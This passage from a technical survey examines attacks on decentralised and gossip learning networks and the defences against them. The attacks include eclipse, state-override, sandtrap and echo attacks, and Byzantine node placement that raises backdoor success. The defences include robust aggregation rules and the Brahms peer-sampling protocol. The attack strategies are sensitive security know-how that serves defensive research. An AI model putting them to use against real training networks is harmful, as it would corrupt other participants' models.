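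An eclipse removes most of the difficulty because the victim's other neighbours also belong to the attacker. The attacker knows what they will send and needs no connections to other honest nodes. The only unknown term in S is the victim's own model. The attacker's messages can also be less extreme. In the example, a lone attacker had to send −20 when every honest model lay between 4 and 6. Four attackers surrounding the same victim can reach the target of 0 by sending −1 each.

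Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a node see only the average of its neighbours' models. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it can block the state-override attack because the attacker no longer sees the individual models it has to cancel. In an eclipse, all of the victim's neighbours are malicious, so there are no honest models to cancel and the method does little to protect the victim.

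### What a node loses when it learns alone

If the attacker echoes the victim's model back to it, the model ends up at c, the best fit to the victim's own data. The harm depends on how far c is from the best fit to all the nodes' data. If all nodes draw their data from the same distribution, the two differ only by sampling error, which shrinks as the victim collects more examples. If the distributions differ, the gap remains however many examples the victim has. For example, a victim whose data contain only the digits 0 to 4 cannot learn from them to recognise a 7.

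An experiment on node failures, with no attacker, shows the mild case of isolation. Palmieri, Boldrini and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Decentralised Learning to Nodes and Data Disruption*, trained handwritten-digit classifiers on 100 nodes, in a graph where a few nodes have most of the links. They switched off the ten most central nodes once average accuracy reached a set level, such as 70% or 80%. This left one large group, several small ones and many isolated nodes. The large group lost almost no accuracy, and the isolated nodes lost 10% to 20%.

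These losses are small for nodes that had to continue alone, since each node in the main experiments had only six or seven images of each digit. The isolated nodes also did much better than nodes that were alone from the start. In the one-number model, an isolated node moves all the way to c and loses everything it learned from others, but these nodes kept much of what they had learned. Palmieri and colleagues add that a node needs some local data to refresh what it knows. In another experiment, they distributed the data unevenly and switched off the nodes that held most of the images of the digits 5 to 9, but every surviving node still had at least ten images of each digit. They did not test survivors that had no images of some digits.

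Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) came close to testing this in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* Their "sandtrap" attack is a state-override attack whose target is the victim's own model. One attacker cancels everything the victim's honest neighbours send, so the victim trains alone, an effect they compare to removing the victim's links. They used eight honest users, one attacker and the same kind of handwritten digits, but divided the images by digit, so each user had roughly one digit. The users formed either a torus (a grid with its edges joined so that everyone has four neighbours) or a dumbbell (two tight groups with a thin connection). All of them used a form of robust aggregation that limits how far each incoming model can move them. The limit was either a constant or an ideal value that a real node could not compute, because it depends on knowing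 who is honest.

| Layout and limit | Average accuracy without an attack | Victim | Other honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, ideal | 83.9% | 15.4% | 62.1% |
| Torus, constant | 87.0% | 9.2% | 49.4% |
| Dumbbell, ideal | 62.6% | 23.5% | 43.3% |
| Dumbbell, constant | 80.8% | 9.0% | 35.3% |

Two of the four victims did no better than a classifier that always gives the same digit, which scores about 10%. The two experiments differ in many ways, including the size of the network and the model, but the difference in data is probably the main reason isolation reduced accuracy by 10% to 20% in one and eliminated nearly all of it in the other.

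Echoing can harm the victim even when data are evenly distributed among users. Pasquini and colleagues tested a related "echo attack" on a torus of 36 users who had equal random shares of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacker estimated which part of the victim's model came from the victim's own data and sent that part back. The victim's model then overfitted, memorising its training images at the expense of general patterns. The gap between its accuracy on training images and on new ones was on average about ten times as large as for other users. Overfitting also makes it easier to tell which images the victim trained on.

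### Why the honest subgraph has to stay connected

The network as a whole needs a connected honest subgraph, in which any two honest nodes can reach each other through honest nodes alone. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, conclude that training on all the honest nodes' data is otherwise impossible. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also assumes this connectivity, and notes that without it each separate part can at most learn its own model.

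A node whose links all lead to Byzantine nodes is cut off from the other honest nodes. Completely eclipsing even one node therefore violates the condition that the honest subgraph be connected. The other honest nodes, if they are still well connected, can agree on a common model, but it will not include anything from the victim's data, and theorems that assume this condition give no guarantee for the victim.

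Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* that, on sparse graphs, whether the condition holds depends on how the honest nodes are linked, which changes with the position of the Byzantine nodes. Counting honest nodes is therefore not enough to check it. A given number of Byzantine nodes may satisfy a theorem's assumptions only if they are well spread.

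In *Disrupting Cross-Community Information Flow in Decentralized Federated Learning*, a paper for the 2026 INFOCOM networking conference, Wang, Chen and colleagues measured what happens when the network splits between nodes with different data. Their network had 100 nodes in four communities of 25, with three links between each pair of communities. Two communities had only the digits 0 to 4, and the other two had only 5 to 9. The attacker knew the whole graph and the data of 12 compromised nodes, and used both to work out which nodes had similar data. It then chose which nodes to disable and which links to cut to separate these groups, with each action using up part of a fixed budget. It acted before training and left the models and data unchanged.

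With a budget of 60, the attacker disabled three nodes and broke twelve links, which disconnected the two halves. Accuracy soon stopped improving, whereas without an attack it rose above 90%. Wang and colleagues do not state the final value, but a node that learns only five of the digits can score no more than about 50% on a test with all ten. With the same budget, targeting the nodes with the most links disabled eight nodes, and targeting those on the most shortest paths disabled nine, but neither attack separated the halves.

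With the lower budget of 30, the attacker disabled two nodes and broke eight of the twelve links between the halves, but final accuracy was only slightly lower than without an attack. The four remaining honest links let each half learn most of what it had to learn from the other. Cutting links therefore does little damage until the last few are gone. Poisoning is different because hostile models do harm in proportion to their weight in the average, even while honest models still arrive.

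Palmieri and colleagues removed ten central nodes from a network of the same size, and the remaining nodes performed almost as well as before. But learning stalled when Wang and colleagues removed three nodes and some links. When a network is split, whether each part has the data it needs matters more than how many nodes it has.

### How a captured node passes the damage on

After an attacker takes over a victim's incoming links, the victim may still send its models to honest nodes, spreading the attacker's influence while following the protocol correctly. Suppose all honest data favour the same value m, and an eclipsed victim has settled 88% of the way from m to the attacker's model a. An honest node gives weight 0.2 to the victim, 0.2 to itself and 0.6 to three unaffected nodes at m. With η = 0.1, it settles 19% of the way towards a, although no Byzantine node has sent it anything. A second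 honest node that gives the first the same weight settles about 4% of the way. Both figures are slightly too low because the other neighbours would also move a little.

In this calculation the damage fades with distance because every honest node trains in every round, which pulls its model back towards m. If the learning rate falls towards zero, this pull disappears. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) proved that a single adversarial node can then bring every other node to a value of its choice by sending that value forever. The proof requires that the adversary can influence every node, directly or through others, and that no node's weights on its neighbours shrink towards zero. It does not require the adversary to surround any node. The result holds only for plain averaging.

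Raynal and colleagues observed this kind of spread in their network of eight honest users, even with the limit on incoming models. Their attacker tried to replace every user's model with one whose parameters were all zero. In the dumbbell, the attacker had only two neighbours and never contacted the other six users. The neighbours' models changed first, and the change then spread from them to the others. In every setting, all eight users had reached the attacker's model by epoch 150 of 300, and their accuracy was 9.8%.

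Capturing one node can also harm other users, because the node stops passing on what they have learned. In the dumbbell experiment with the sandtrap attack, the victim was the bridge between a group of three honest users and a group of four. Once it stopped relaying models reliably, the network was in effect split, and each group learned mostly from its own members. The group of three ended with an accuracy of 24.7% or 35.8%, depending on the limit, and the group of four with 45.2% or 48.8%.

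### Where attackers sit in the graph

Several studies examine which nodes an attacker should corrupt when the graph is fixed and it can corrupt only a limited number of them. They measure the effect of a corrupted node's position, as Wang and colleagues measured the effect of disconnection. Unlike in the flooding experiments of Belal and colleagues, no attacker in this work fills a victim's view, so the results are indirect evidence about eclipse attacks.

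An early example is *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* by Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024), which compared five kinds of graph with 100 or 150 nodes, up to 30% of them Byzantine. All nodes had similar sets of handwritten digit images to train on. The Byzantine nodes followed the protocol but added a small mark to a fifth of their images and labelled those images 0. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misclassify any image with the mark.

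The position of the corrupted nodes mattered most in graphs where the number of links per node follows Zipf's law, with a few nodes having very many links and most having very few. Corrupting the nodes with the most links, instead of random ones, changed honest nodes' accuracy by 38% on average on ordinary images and by 48% on marked images. In small-world graphs, where each node has about 20 links, the differences were 6% and 1%. Some of the effect in the Zipf graphs may come from eclipses. With the exponent of 2 that Pham and colleagues used, Zipf's law gives about 60% of nodes a single neighbour, and an attacker that takes over that neighbour has eclipsed the node. When a node has 20 neighbours and 30% of all nodes are Byzantine, its neighbours are practically never all Byzantine by chance.

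Corrupting the nodes with the most links is not always the best strategy, because they may be close together and influence the same nodes. *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) compared random positions, central ones, positions spread far apart, and a mixture of the last two. Most of the networks had 25 nodes, five of them adversarial, and classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The adversaries trained on images they had altered to increase the error, and ignored all incoming models. The results are averages over 20 random graphs of each kind.

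When each node had links only to nearby nodes and all had similar data, final accuracy was 34.3% with central attackers, 21.4% with random ones, 20.6% with spread-out ones and 19.9% with the mixture. Spreading the attackers out lowered final accuracy by only about a point more than placing them randomly, but it did the damage sooner. With spread-out attackers, accuracy reached its lowest point after about 60 epochs, while random attackers had not brought it that low after 100. In graphs with a few strong hubs, central attackers did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 19.3%. When links were completely random, the attackers' positions hardly mattered. With uneven data, where each node had three of the ten classes, accuracy under attack was much lower and the gaps between strategies were smaller.

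*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Gabrielli and Tolomei, 2026) replaces such rules of thumb with a score calculated from the averaging weights. If W is the matrix of all the weights wᵢⱼ, then Wᵗ gives how much of each node's model reaches every other node after t rounds. The score is the sum of these amounts from Byzantine to honest nodes over all rounds of training, divided by the number of honest nodes. A search algorithm then looks for the set of Byzantine nodes with the highest score, without training any models.

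The test used 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine, and ran for 30 rounds, again with handwritten digits and similar data on all nodes. One attack added a fixed disturbance to the models, and the other planted a backdoor. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points and the share of marked images on which the backdoor worked, both for random positions and for those the search found.

| Graph | Accuracy loss, random | Accuracy loss, optimised | Backdoor, random | Backdoor, optimised |
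|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tight groups in a ring | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Ten tight groups with more links between them | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| A few hubs with many links | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 59.5% |
| Five loosely linked communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 64.7% |
| Dense core and sparse periphery | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Links only between nearby nodes | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 48.9% |

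These are averages of five runs, and some of the backdoor figures are uncertain by about ten points either way, but the pattern is clear. Position makes little difference when all nodes have similar places in the graph, but can triple the success of a backdoor when their places differ. The backdoor also reached honest nodes without any Byzantine neighbours, because other honest nodes absorbed it and passed it on.

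Where the attackers sit in the network can also change how effective a defence appears. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated an earlier test of BALANCE, a robust aggregation method, with 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine. When they moved the Byzantine nodes to the positions they had found by search, the backdoor's success rate rose from 39.2% to 99.8% on a random graph and from 16.0% to 82.4% on a ring.

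An attacker that wants to lower the network's average accuracy should avoid surrounding any node completely. With the weights used, every node has the same total influence in each round, so position only determines how much of the Byzantine nodes' influence reaches honest nodes and how much returns to Byzantine ones. A completely surrounded node has only Byzantine neighbours, so it passes everything it absorbs back to them. Because the damage does not spread to other honest nodes, average accuracy is also a poor way to detect an eclipse. If one of 45 honest nodes fell from 90% to 10%, the average would drop by less than two points.

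Attackers also gain less from a good position when the graph changes. Piaseczny and colleagues made nodes and links fail at random after the attackers had chosen their positions. On the graphs with links between nearby nodes, the mixed strategy lowered accuracy to 21.9% when 10% of nodes and 2% of links failed, but only to 27.6% when 30% of nodes and 20% of links failed. On the graphs with hubs, random positions gave the lowest final accuracy in all but the mildest of the four failure settings. The graph changes far more in a gossip learning network that refreshes its views every round, so an attacker can keep a good position there only by repeatedly getting its addresses into the right views.

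## Why robust averaging fails a surrounded node

Robust aggregation acts on models after they arrive. The case for it, in a network where each node has v neighbours, rests on three premises:

1. The rule limits the harm to a node if at most b of its v neighbours are Byzantine.
2. Every honest node's view respects that limit in every round.
3. The honest subgraph stays connected, so that what one honest node learns can reach all the others.

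If all three premises hold, every honest node can learn from all the honest data. An eclipse attack makes the second and third false by raising the victim's number of Byzantine neighbours to v, which is more than any b, and cutting the victim off from the honest subgraph. The first is still true because it covers only nodes with at most b Byzantine neighbours, but the victim is no longer one of them.

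In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker cannot change the communication graph and that the honest nodes form a connected subgraph. They call the second assumption critical because it rules out an honest node with only malicious neighbours. According to Raynal and colleagues, the standard threat model likewise excludes attackers whose position splits the honest nodes. An attacker who floods nodes' views with Byzantine addresses violates these assumptions.

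Evaluations of robust aggregation rarely test the second premise hard either. Gabrielli and Tolomei compared how seven papers on attacks and defences placed their Byzantine nodes. Most placed them at random or ad hoc, and none searched for the most harmful positions.

Random views sometimes have a Byzantine majority by chance, and they exceed a lower limit on Byzantine nodes much more often. If 30% of all nodes are Byzantine and each view contains 20 nodes, about 39% of views contain more than six Byzantine nodes, so a rule that tolerates at most six (b = 6) often loses its guarantee. About 5% of views exceed b = 9, the largest possible minority.

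### Comparing neighbours with one another

The median and the trimmed mean are the simplest robust rules. Both treat each of the model's parameters separately. For one parameter, let x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ᵥ₎ be the neighbours' values in ascending order. The median is the middle value. The trimmed mean drops the b lowest and the b highest values and averages the rest:

(x₍b+1₎ + … + x₍v−b₎) / (v − 2b)

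Suppose a node has five honest neighbours with the values 4, 5, 5, 6 and 7, and an attacker replaces some of them with nodes that send 1,000. With b = 2, the trimmed mean keeps only the middle value, so it equals the median.

| Values received | Byzantine neighbours | Plain average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 | 0 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 4, 5, 6, 1,000, 1,000 | 2 | 403 | 6 |
| 5, 6, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 3 | 602.2 | 1,000 |
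| 1,000 five times | 5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With two Byzantine neighbours, the median still lies within the range of the honest values. With three, the honest values become the outliers and the median is worse than the plain average. This can happen before the victim is completely surrounded. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* notes that the trimmed mean works only if every honest node has an honest majority among its neighbours and the honest nodes are densely connected.

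Robust averaging may fail even when most of a node's neighbours are honest, if the nodes' data are uneven. Fang and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits on 20 nodes with ten neighbours each. Four nodes were malicious, so no node could have a malicious majority among its neighbours. About 80% of each node's images showed a single digit. Under a poisoning attack designed against the trimmed mean, the highest error rate among honest nodes using that rule rose from 0.11 to 0.81, although each node was given the exact share of its neighbours that was malicious. For the median, the highest error rate rose from 0.14 to 0.63. When each node had only three of the ten digits, the median's highest error rate was 0.56 even without an attack, probably because the median drops the values of the few nodes with images of a given digit.

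The problem gets worse when a node's neighbours change from round to round. In another test, Fang and colleagues gave each node a 20% chance of dropping out in any round. Under an attack that sends random noise, the median's error rose from 0.15 with all nodes connected to 0.90 with dropouts. One likely reason is that the dropouts occasionally left some nodes with mostly malicious neighbours. A node with four malicious neighbours out of ten would receive more malicious than honest models in about 4% of rounds, or roughly 76 of the 2,000 rounds in the test.

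### Comparing each neighbour with the node's own model

Other rules use the node's own model as the reference, since it is the only one guaranteed to be honest. These rules do not need a majority vote, so they are more promising for a node with mostly hostile neighbours.

ClippedGossip shortens the difference between a neighbour's model and the node's own if it exceeds a limit τ:

xᵢ(next) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τ)]

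clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ/‖z‖)

Here ‖z‖ is the length of z, so ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ is the distance between two models. If a node's model is 4 and τ = 1, a neighbour that sends 1,000 has the same effect as one that sends 5.

Clipped Sum, from *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, clips differences in the same way and adds them up:

xᵢ(next) = xᵢ − s Σⱼ wᵢⱼ clip(xᵢ − xⱼ, τ)

The step size s controls how far the node moves. The practical version, CS₊, recalculates τ each time. If all neighbours have equal weight, τ is the 2b-th largest distance between the node's model and its neighbours' models. Geometric Trimmed Sum, from the same paper, discards the b most distant models and sums the remaining differences without clipping. When all nodes are connected and have equal weights, it amounts to averaging with the nearest models, as in MoNNA.

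BALANCE, the method of Fang and colleagues, rejects distant models altogether. In round t of T, node i accepts node j's model only if

‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ γ e^(−κt/T) ‖xᵢ‖

It then computes

xᵢ(next) = α xᵢ + (1 − α) × (average of the accepted models)

The parameter γ sets the initial radius, κ sets how fast the radius shrinks, and α is the weight of the node's own model. With the paper's default values (γ = 0.3, κ = 1 and α = 0.5), the radius falls from 30% to 11% of the length of the node's own model by the end of training. Accepted models can therefore move the node by at most 15% of that length per round at first and 5.5% at the end.

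CS₊ and Geometric Trimmed Sum have no such fixed cap. If five Byzantine neighbours all send 1,000 to a node whose model is 4, and b = 1, the second-largest distance is 996, so CS₊ clips nothing. Geometric Trimmed Sum discards one of the five models and uses the other four. The attacker controls every distance the node measures, so it also controls any threshold based on those distances.

The ideal limit in the tests of Raynal and colleagues, which a real node cannot compute, comes from the theory of ClippedGossip:

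τ = √[ (1/δᵢ) Σ wᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² ]

The sum runs over honest neighbours only, and δᵢ is the total weight of the Byzantine ones. An eclipsed node has no honest neighbours, so the sum is empty and τ = 0. The node then ignores all its neighbours, so it would train alone even if it could tell exactly which ones were honest.

### How small shifts add up

A cap on each round's shift does not cap the total in the same way. Take the one-number model of a surrounded victim again, in which the victim gives weight w to its own model, has learning rate η, and has data that favour c. If its neighbours push in the same direction every round and the victim clips at a fixed τ, they move it by (1 − w)τ per round. Local training pulls it back towards c, and the two forces balance at

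θ* = c + (1 − w) τ (1 − η)/η

With w = 0.2, τ = 1 and η = 0.1, the neighbours move the victim by only 0.8 per round, but it ends up 7.2 away from c, covering 90% of that distance in about 22 rounds. With η = 0.01, it ends up 79.2 away. Clipping still improves on plain averaging, which lets the attacker move the victim any distance, but it protects less as the learning rate falls.

The guarantee for BALANCE has the same weakness. For a strongly convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, Fang and colleagues prove that each honest node's expected excess loss eventually falls to at most

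2Lηδ²/μ + 2γρψ(1 − α)/(μη)

L and μ describe the curvature of the loss, δ² bounds the noise in the gradients, and ρ and ψ bound the lengths of the gradient and the model. The second term comes from the models the node accepts. It grows as the learning rate η shrinks, and disappears at α = 1, when the node ignores its neighbours. The proof also assumes that all nodes draw their data from the same distribution. The result therefore bounds how much neighbours can harm a node, without showing how much they help it.

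### The 2023 tests

Raynal and colleagues tested ClippedGossip, under its earlier name of self-centred clipping, against their state-override and sandtrap attacks, with a single attacker among nine users. They considered all of the method's assumptions satisfied, and honest models were the majority in every neighbourhood. Clipping slowed the attacks but did not stop them. In the dumbbell network, with the ideal clipping limit, the squared distance between the models of the attacker's neighbours and the attacker's target fell from 82 to 1 in 30 epochs, and by epoch 60 it was below 0.01 for every user.

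The ideal limit gave less protection than a constant one against the state-override attack. As the attacker shifted honest models, the distances between them grew. The ideal limit is calculated from those distances, so it also grew and allowed larger shifts in the following epochs. The attack was also faster in the torus, where the attacker had four neighbours, than in the dumbbell, where it had two and each of them averaged over more users.

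These results are consistent with the convergence theorem for ClippedGossip, which only guarantees that training ends within a margin of a good model. The margin is proportional to δ_max ζ²/γ², where δ_max is the largest Byzantine weight around any honest node, ζ² measures how much honest gradients differ, and γ is the spectral gap of the honest subgraph (unrelated to the γ in BALANCE). Each user had data for roughly one digit and there were few links, so the margin may have been wide enough to include useless models.

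### The breakdown point

The *Unified Breakdown Analysis* makes the limit more precise. It measures the connectivity of the honest subgraph by μ₂, its algebraic connectivity, which is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the links and their weights. μ₂ is 0 if the subgraph is in separate pieces, and rises as the subgraph becomes harder to split. Let b be the largest total weight of Byzantine neighbours around any honest node. If every link has weight 1, b is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours of any honest node.

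An algorithm counts as robust if one application brings honest models closer, on average, to their original mean. The paper proves that if

2b ≥ μ₂

then no algorithm can be robust on every graph with those values of b and μ₂. This remains true however many honest neighbours each node has. CS₊ is robust if 4b < μ₂, so it comes within a factor of two of the best possible. Geometric Trimmed Sum has a guarantee for 8b < μ₂, as does ClippedGossip with the ideal limit.

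The following table applies these conditions to some examples, with weight 1 on every link. The third column gives the largest b below the general limit, and the fourth gives the largest b for which CS₊ has a guarantee.

| Honest subgraph | μ₂ | General limit | CS₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 nodes, all connected to one another | 70 | 34 | 17 |
| Large random graph, 20 honest neighbours each | about 11 | 5 | 2 |
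| Torus of nine users with the attacker removed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of 20 nodes | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any graph with an eclipsed honest node | 0 | none | none |

In a fully connected graph, the general limit corresponds to the classic result that fewer than a third of the nodes may be Byzantine, and the limit for CS₊ corresponds to fewer than a fifth. Sparse graphs tolerate much less. No algorithm can guarantee robustness just because a node has 20 honest neighbours and six Byzantine ones, even though that is a large honest majority.

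The torus in the table is the one Raynal and colleagues used. Its single attacker gives b = 1, so 2b = μ₂ and no algorithm can offer the general guarantee. The dumbbell is worse, because a single honest user connects its two groups and μ₂ is at most 1. The theorem shows that every algorithm fails on some graph with the same b and μ₂, though not necessarily on these two. Still, it makes the results less surprising.

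Even when b is small enough for a rule's guarantee to hold, the honest models can drift. Repeated exchanges bring them arbitrarily close to one another, but each exchange may also move their mean. On a poorly connected graph, the total movement can exceed the original disagreement between the nodes. The paper also describes an attack that finds where the graph is most weakly connected and pushes the nodes on either side in opposite directions. In a test on handwritten digits, this attack did more damage to ClippedGossip and Geometric Trimmed Sum than two earlier attacks did, while CS₊ still performed well.

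Adding links between honest nodes raises μ₂ but requires more communication. If a node is eclipsed, μ₂ is 0 however well connected the rest of the network is, so the condition 2b < μ₂ fails for every b.

The follow-up paper *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Hendrikx and Dieuleveut, 2026) derives a robust algorithm from a different mathematical formulation of the problem. Its convergence guarantees cover only the simpler task of agreeing on an average.

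### Filters for nodes with mostly hostile neighbours

Some filters work even when most of a node's neighbours are malicious, which is the best reply to the argument above. In the test with four malicious nodes out of 20, BALANCE's highest error was 0.11 under both the attack on the trimmed mean and an adaptive attack designed against BALANCE. ClippedGossip's error was 0.91 under both. BALANCE also withstood the adaptive attack when 16 of the 20 nodes were malicious, so that an honest node had at most three honest neighbours among its ten.

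DFL-Dual, which Sun, Liu and colleagues, in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, presented in 2024, is designed for this situation. Its threat model allows attackers to gather around an honest node and outnumber its honest neighbours. Each node filters the models it receives as follows:

1. It computes the distance between every pair of models, including its own.
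2. From each model's latest change, it reconstructs a small artificial dataset that resembles the sender's data in distribution but not in detail. It measures how much these datasets differ and adds this to the distance between the models.
3. For each model, it splits the others into two groups by their combined distance to that model. It selects the group that points in a direction more similar to its own model, and uses the distances within that group to give the model a divergence score.
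4. It splits all the models into two groups by divergence score, again selects the group more similar to its own model, and averages the models in it.

Sun and colleagues tested this with ten nodes, six of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. The table shows average accuracy on handwritten digits. Without an attack, plain averaging reached 95.4%.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Median-based rule | DFL-Dual |
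|---|---|---|---|
| Training on false labels | 26.1% | 50.3% | 96.6% |
| Models crafted to defeat another robust rule, Krum | 71.1% | 26.1% | 96.1% |
| Training data optimised to cause errors | 25.8% | 22.2% | 95.1% |

When Byzantine nodes magnified their models to plant a backdoor, the backdoor worked on 0.5% of marked images with DFL-Dual and on 100% with plain averaging. DFL-Dual needed the comparison with the node's own model in steps 3 and 4. When Sun and colleagues instead selected the group with the smaller distances, the backdoor worked on 95% of marked images. With the full method, the backdoor's success rate stayed low even when eight of the ten nodes were Byzantine.

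These results show that a node can withstand a hostile majority among its neighbours. But in the test with eight Byzantine nodes, the two honest nodes were connected to each other, so the filter had an honest model to find. In a complete eclipse there is none, and the best a filter can do is reject every model it receives, which leaves the victim to train alone.

Fang and colleagues found that when nodes trained alone on the uneven digits, the highest error was 0.29, compared with 0.10 when they cooperated. An error of 0.29 is still far better than the roughly 0.90 that plain averaging gave under most of the attacks, so a good filter is worth having even in an eclipse. If each node has examples of only three digits, however, a node training alone can classify at most about 30% of a balanced test set correctly, so its error is at least 0.70. With honest neighbours available, BALANCE kept the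 highest error in that setting to 0.14, even under attack.

Uneven data also make it harder to tell malicious models from honest ones. A node that has never had an image of a 7 can learn to recognise one only by accepting models that differ from its own, but a wider acceptance radius also admits more malicious models. Fang and colleagues found that BALANCE's error rose when γ was too large, because nodes accepted malicious models, and when κ was too large, because the shrinking radius excluded honest ones.

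The ClippedGossip paper shows that better ways of comparing models cannot solve this in general. Suppose a group of honest nodes, A, all hold the value 0. One link connects A to another honest group, B, and a second connects it to a Byzantine node that simulates a group just like B. In the first case, B's nodes hold 0 and the simulated group holds 1. In the second, these values are swapped. Group A receives the same information in both cases, but the correct average is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so any rule must give a wrong answer in at least one of them.

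An eclipsed node is in a worse position than group A because it has no link to a real group B. The attacker can simulate a network of honest-looking nodes whose data differ from the victim's. It can also send back copies of the victim's own model. The copies are at zero distance from the victim's model and point in the same direction, so they pass the tests of both BALANCE and DFL-Dual, but the victim learns nothing from anyone else.

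### A more cautious successor

*Screen Before You Fetch* (Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SketchGuard, which builds on BALANCE to reduce the data nodes exchange for filtering, but makes stricter assumptions about neighbours. Each node first sends its neighbours a short numerical summary of its model, called a sketch. A neighbour downloads the full model only if the sketch is close enough to its own, and then applies BALANCE's test to the full model. Under attack, SketchGuard transferred 30% less data than a full exchange, and its test error stayed within 0.003 of BALANCE's.

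The analysis proves that accepted Byzantine neighbours with total weight b can move a node by at most b times the acceptance radius in one round. It requires that fewer than half of every honest node's neighbours be Byzantine, counting false identities. Rangwala and colleagues further assume that the honest nodes remain connected in every round through links where both nodes accept each other's models. This is a stronger assumption than that the honest subgraph is connected, because a filter that rejects too many honest models can violate it even if no one attacks the links.

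SketchGuard also specifies that when no neighbour passes the test, the node keeps its own model and continues training. BALANCE's formula is undefined in this case because it divides by the number of accepted models. If the node's neighbours stay the same, it may reject them all again in the next round.

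## Random neighbour sampling that resists flooding

The other way to protect a node is to keep honest addresses in its view, because a filter cannot supply honest models that never arrived. Several protocols counter flooding by making the node choose among distinct addresses, so that repeating an address does not make it more likely to be chosen.

### A slot that ignores repetition

Suppose a node's view has a single slot and there are five other nodes. A, B and C are honest, and X and Y are Byzantine. Before any messages arrive, the node draws a secret random function that assigns a number to every possible address. The slot keeps the address with the lowest number of those received so far. Suppose the function gives A 62, B 17, C 88, X 41 and Y 73.

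| Address that arrives | Its number | Slot afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Y, once | 73 | Y |
| X, 1,000 times | 41 | X |
| A, once | 62 | X |
| Y, 1,000 times | 73 | X |
| B, once | 17 | B |
| X, another 1,000 times | 41 | B |
| C, once | 88 | B |

B keeps the slot even though it arrived only once. Over the random choice of function, each of the five addresses is equally likely to have the lowest number, so the slot ends up with a Byzantine address with probability 2/5. If the node had instead picked one of the 3,004 messages at random, it would have chosen X or Y 99.9% of the time.

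The function has to be secret because an attacker who knew it could look for addresses that it maps to low numbers. A longer view needs a separate function for each slot, which makes the slots independent draws.

This rule does not help if no honest address ever reaches the node. It also counts identities rather than machines, so an attacker with eight identities instead of two would win the slot with probability 8/11.

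### Brahms

Bortnikov, Gurevich and colleagues (2009), in *Brahms*, built a full protocol around such slots, which they had first presented at a conference in 2008. A Brahms node keeps two lists. Its sample list consists of slots like the one above. Its view is an ordinary gossip view, through which it learns new addresses. With a view of 20 and typical settings, a node does the following in each round:

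1. It pushes its own address to nine random peers from its view, and pulls the views of nine random peers.
2. It offers every address it receives to every slot in the sample list.
3. If more than nine pushes have arrived, it suspects an attack and leaves its view unchanged.
4. Otherwise, it builds a new view from nine of the pushed addresses, nine of the pulled addresses and two from the sample list.

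The node also periodically pings the nodes in its sample list. If one does not answer, the node resets the slot that held it with a new random function.

The protocol assumes that each node has only one identity and that every new node's first view contains some addresses of honest nodes. It must also require nodes to spend a resource to push, for example by solving a computational puzzle or paying in a virtual currency, so that the adversary can send at most a share p of all pushes.

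Under these conditions, Bortnikov and colleagues prove that every slot in the sample list converges to an independent, uniform draw from all active nodes. The proof requires the honest nodes to stay connected to one another, and it applies once nodes stop joining and leaving. In simulations of up to 4,000 nodes, 20% of them Byzantine, more than half of the slots held their final node within 15 rounds. The Byzantine share of the sample list rose at first and then fell back to 20%.

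The guarantee for the view is much weaker. If x is the Byzantine share of the average view, the settings above change it from one round to the next as follows:

x(next) = 0.45 · p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − x)) + 0.45 · (2x − x²) + 0.1 · f

The first term comes from pushes. Honest nodes waste a share x of their pushes on Byzantine nodes, so as x grows, Byzantine pushes make up a larger share of those that honest nodes receive. The second term, 2x − x², comes from pulls. It equals 1 − (1 − x)², and the squaring makes false replies so effective. The third term comes from the sample list, which by then contains only the fair share f.

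The share settles where x(next) = x. The table gives this value for p = f, and the value when nodes fill the view half from pushes and half from pulls, without using the sample list.

| f | View without the sample list | View with the sample list | Sample list itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% | 64% | 52% | 20% |
| 30% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| 40% | 100% | 84% | 40% |

Simulations with 1,000 nodes matched the formula. Without the sample list, the only stable value when p exceeds one third is 100%, and Bortnikov and colleagues noted in the 2008 version that this isolates every honest node. Taking a tenth of the view from the sample list rules out this outcome for any p below 1.

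Pulls cause most of the damage here. With pushes alone, x would settle at p/(1 − p), or 25% for p = 0.2. Bortnikov and colleagues keep the pulls because earlier work on gossip showed that a network needs both pushes and pulls to avoid splitting apart or forming a star around a few nodes.

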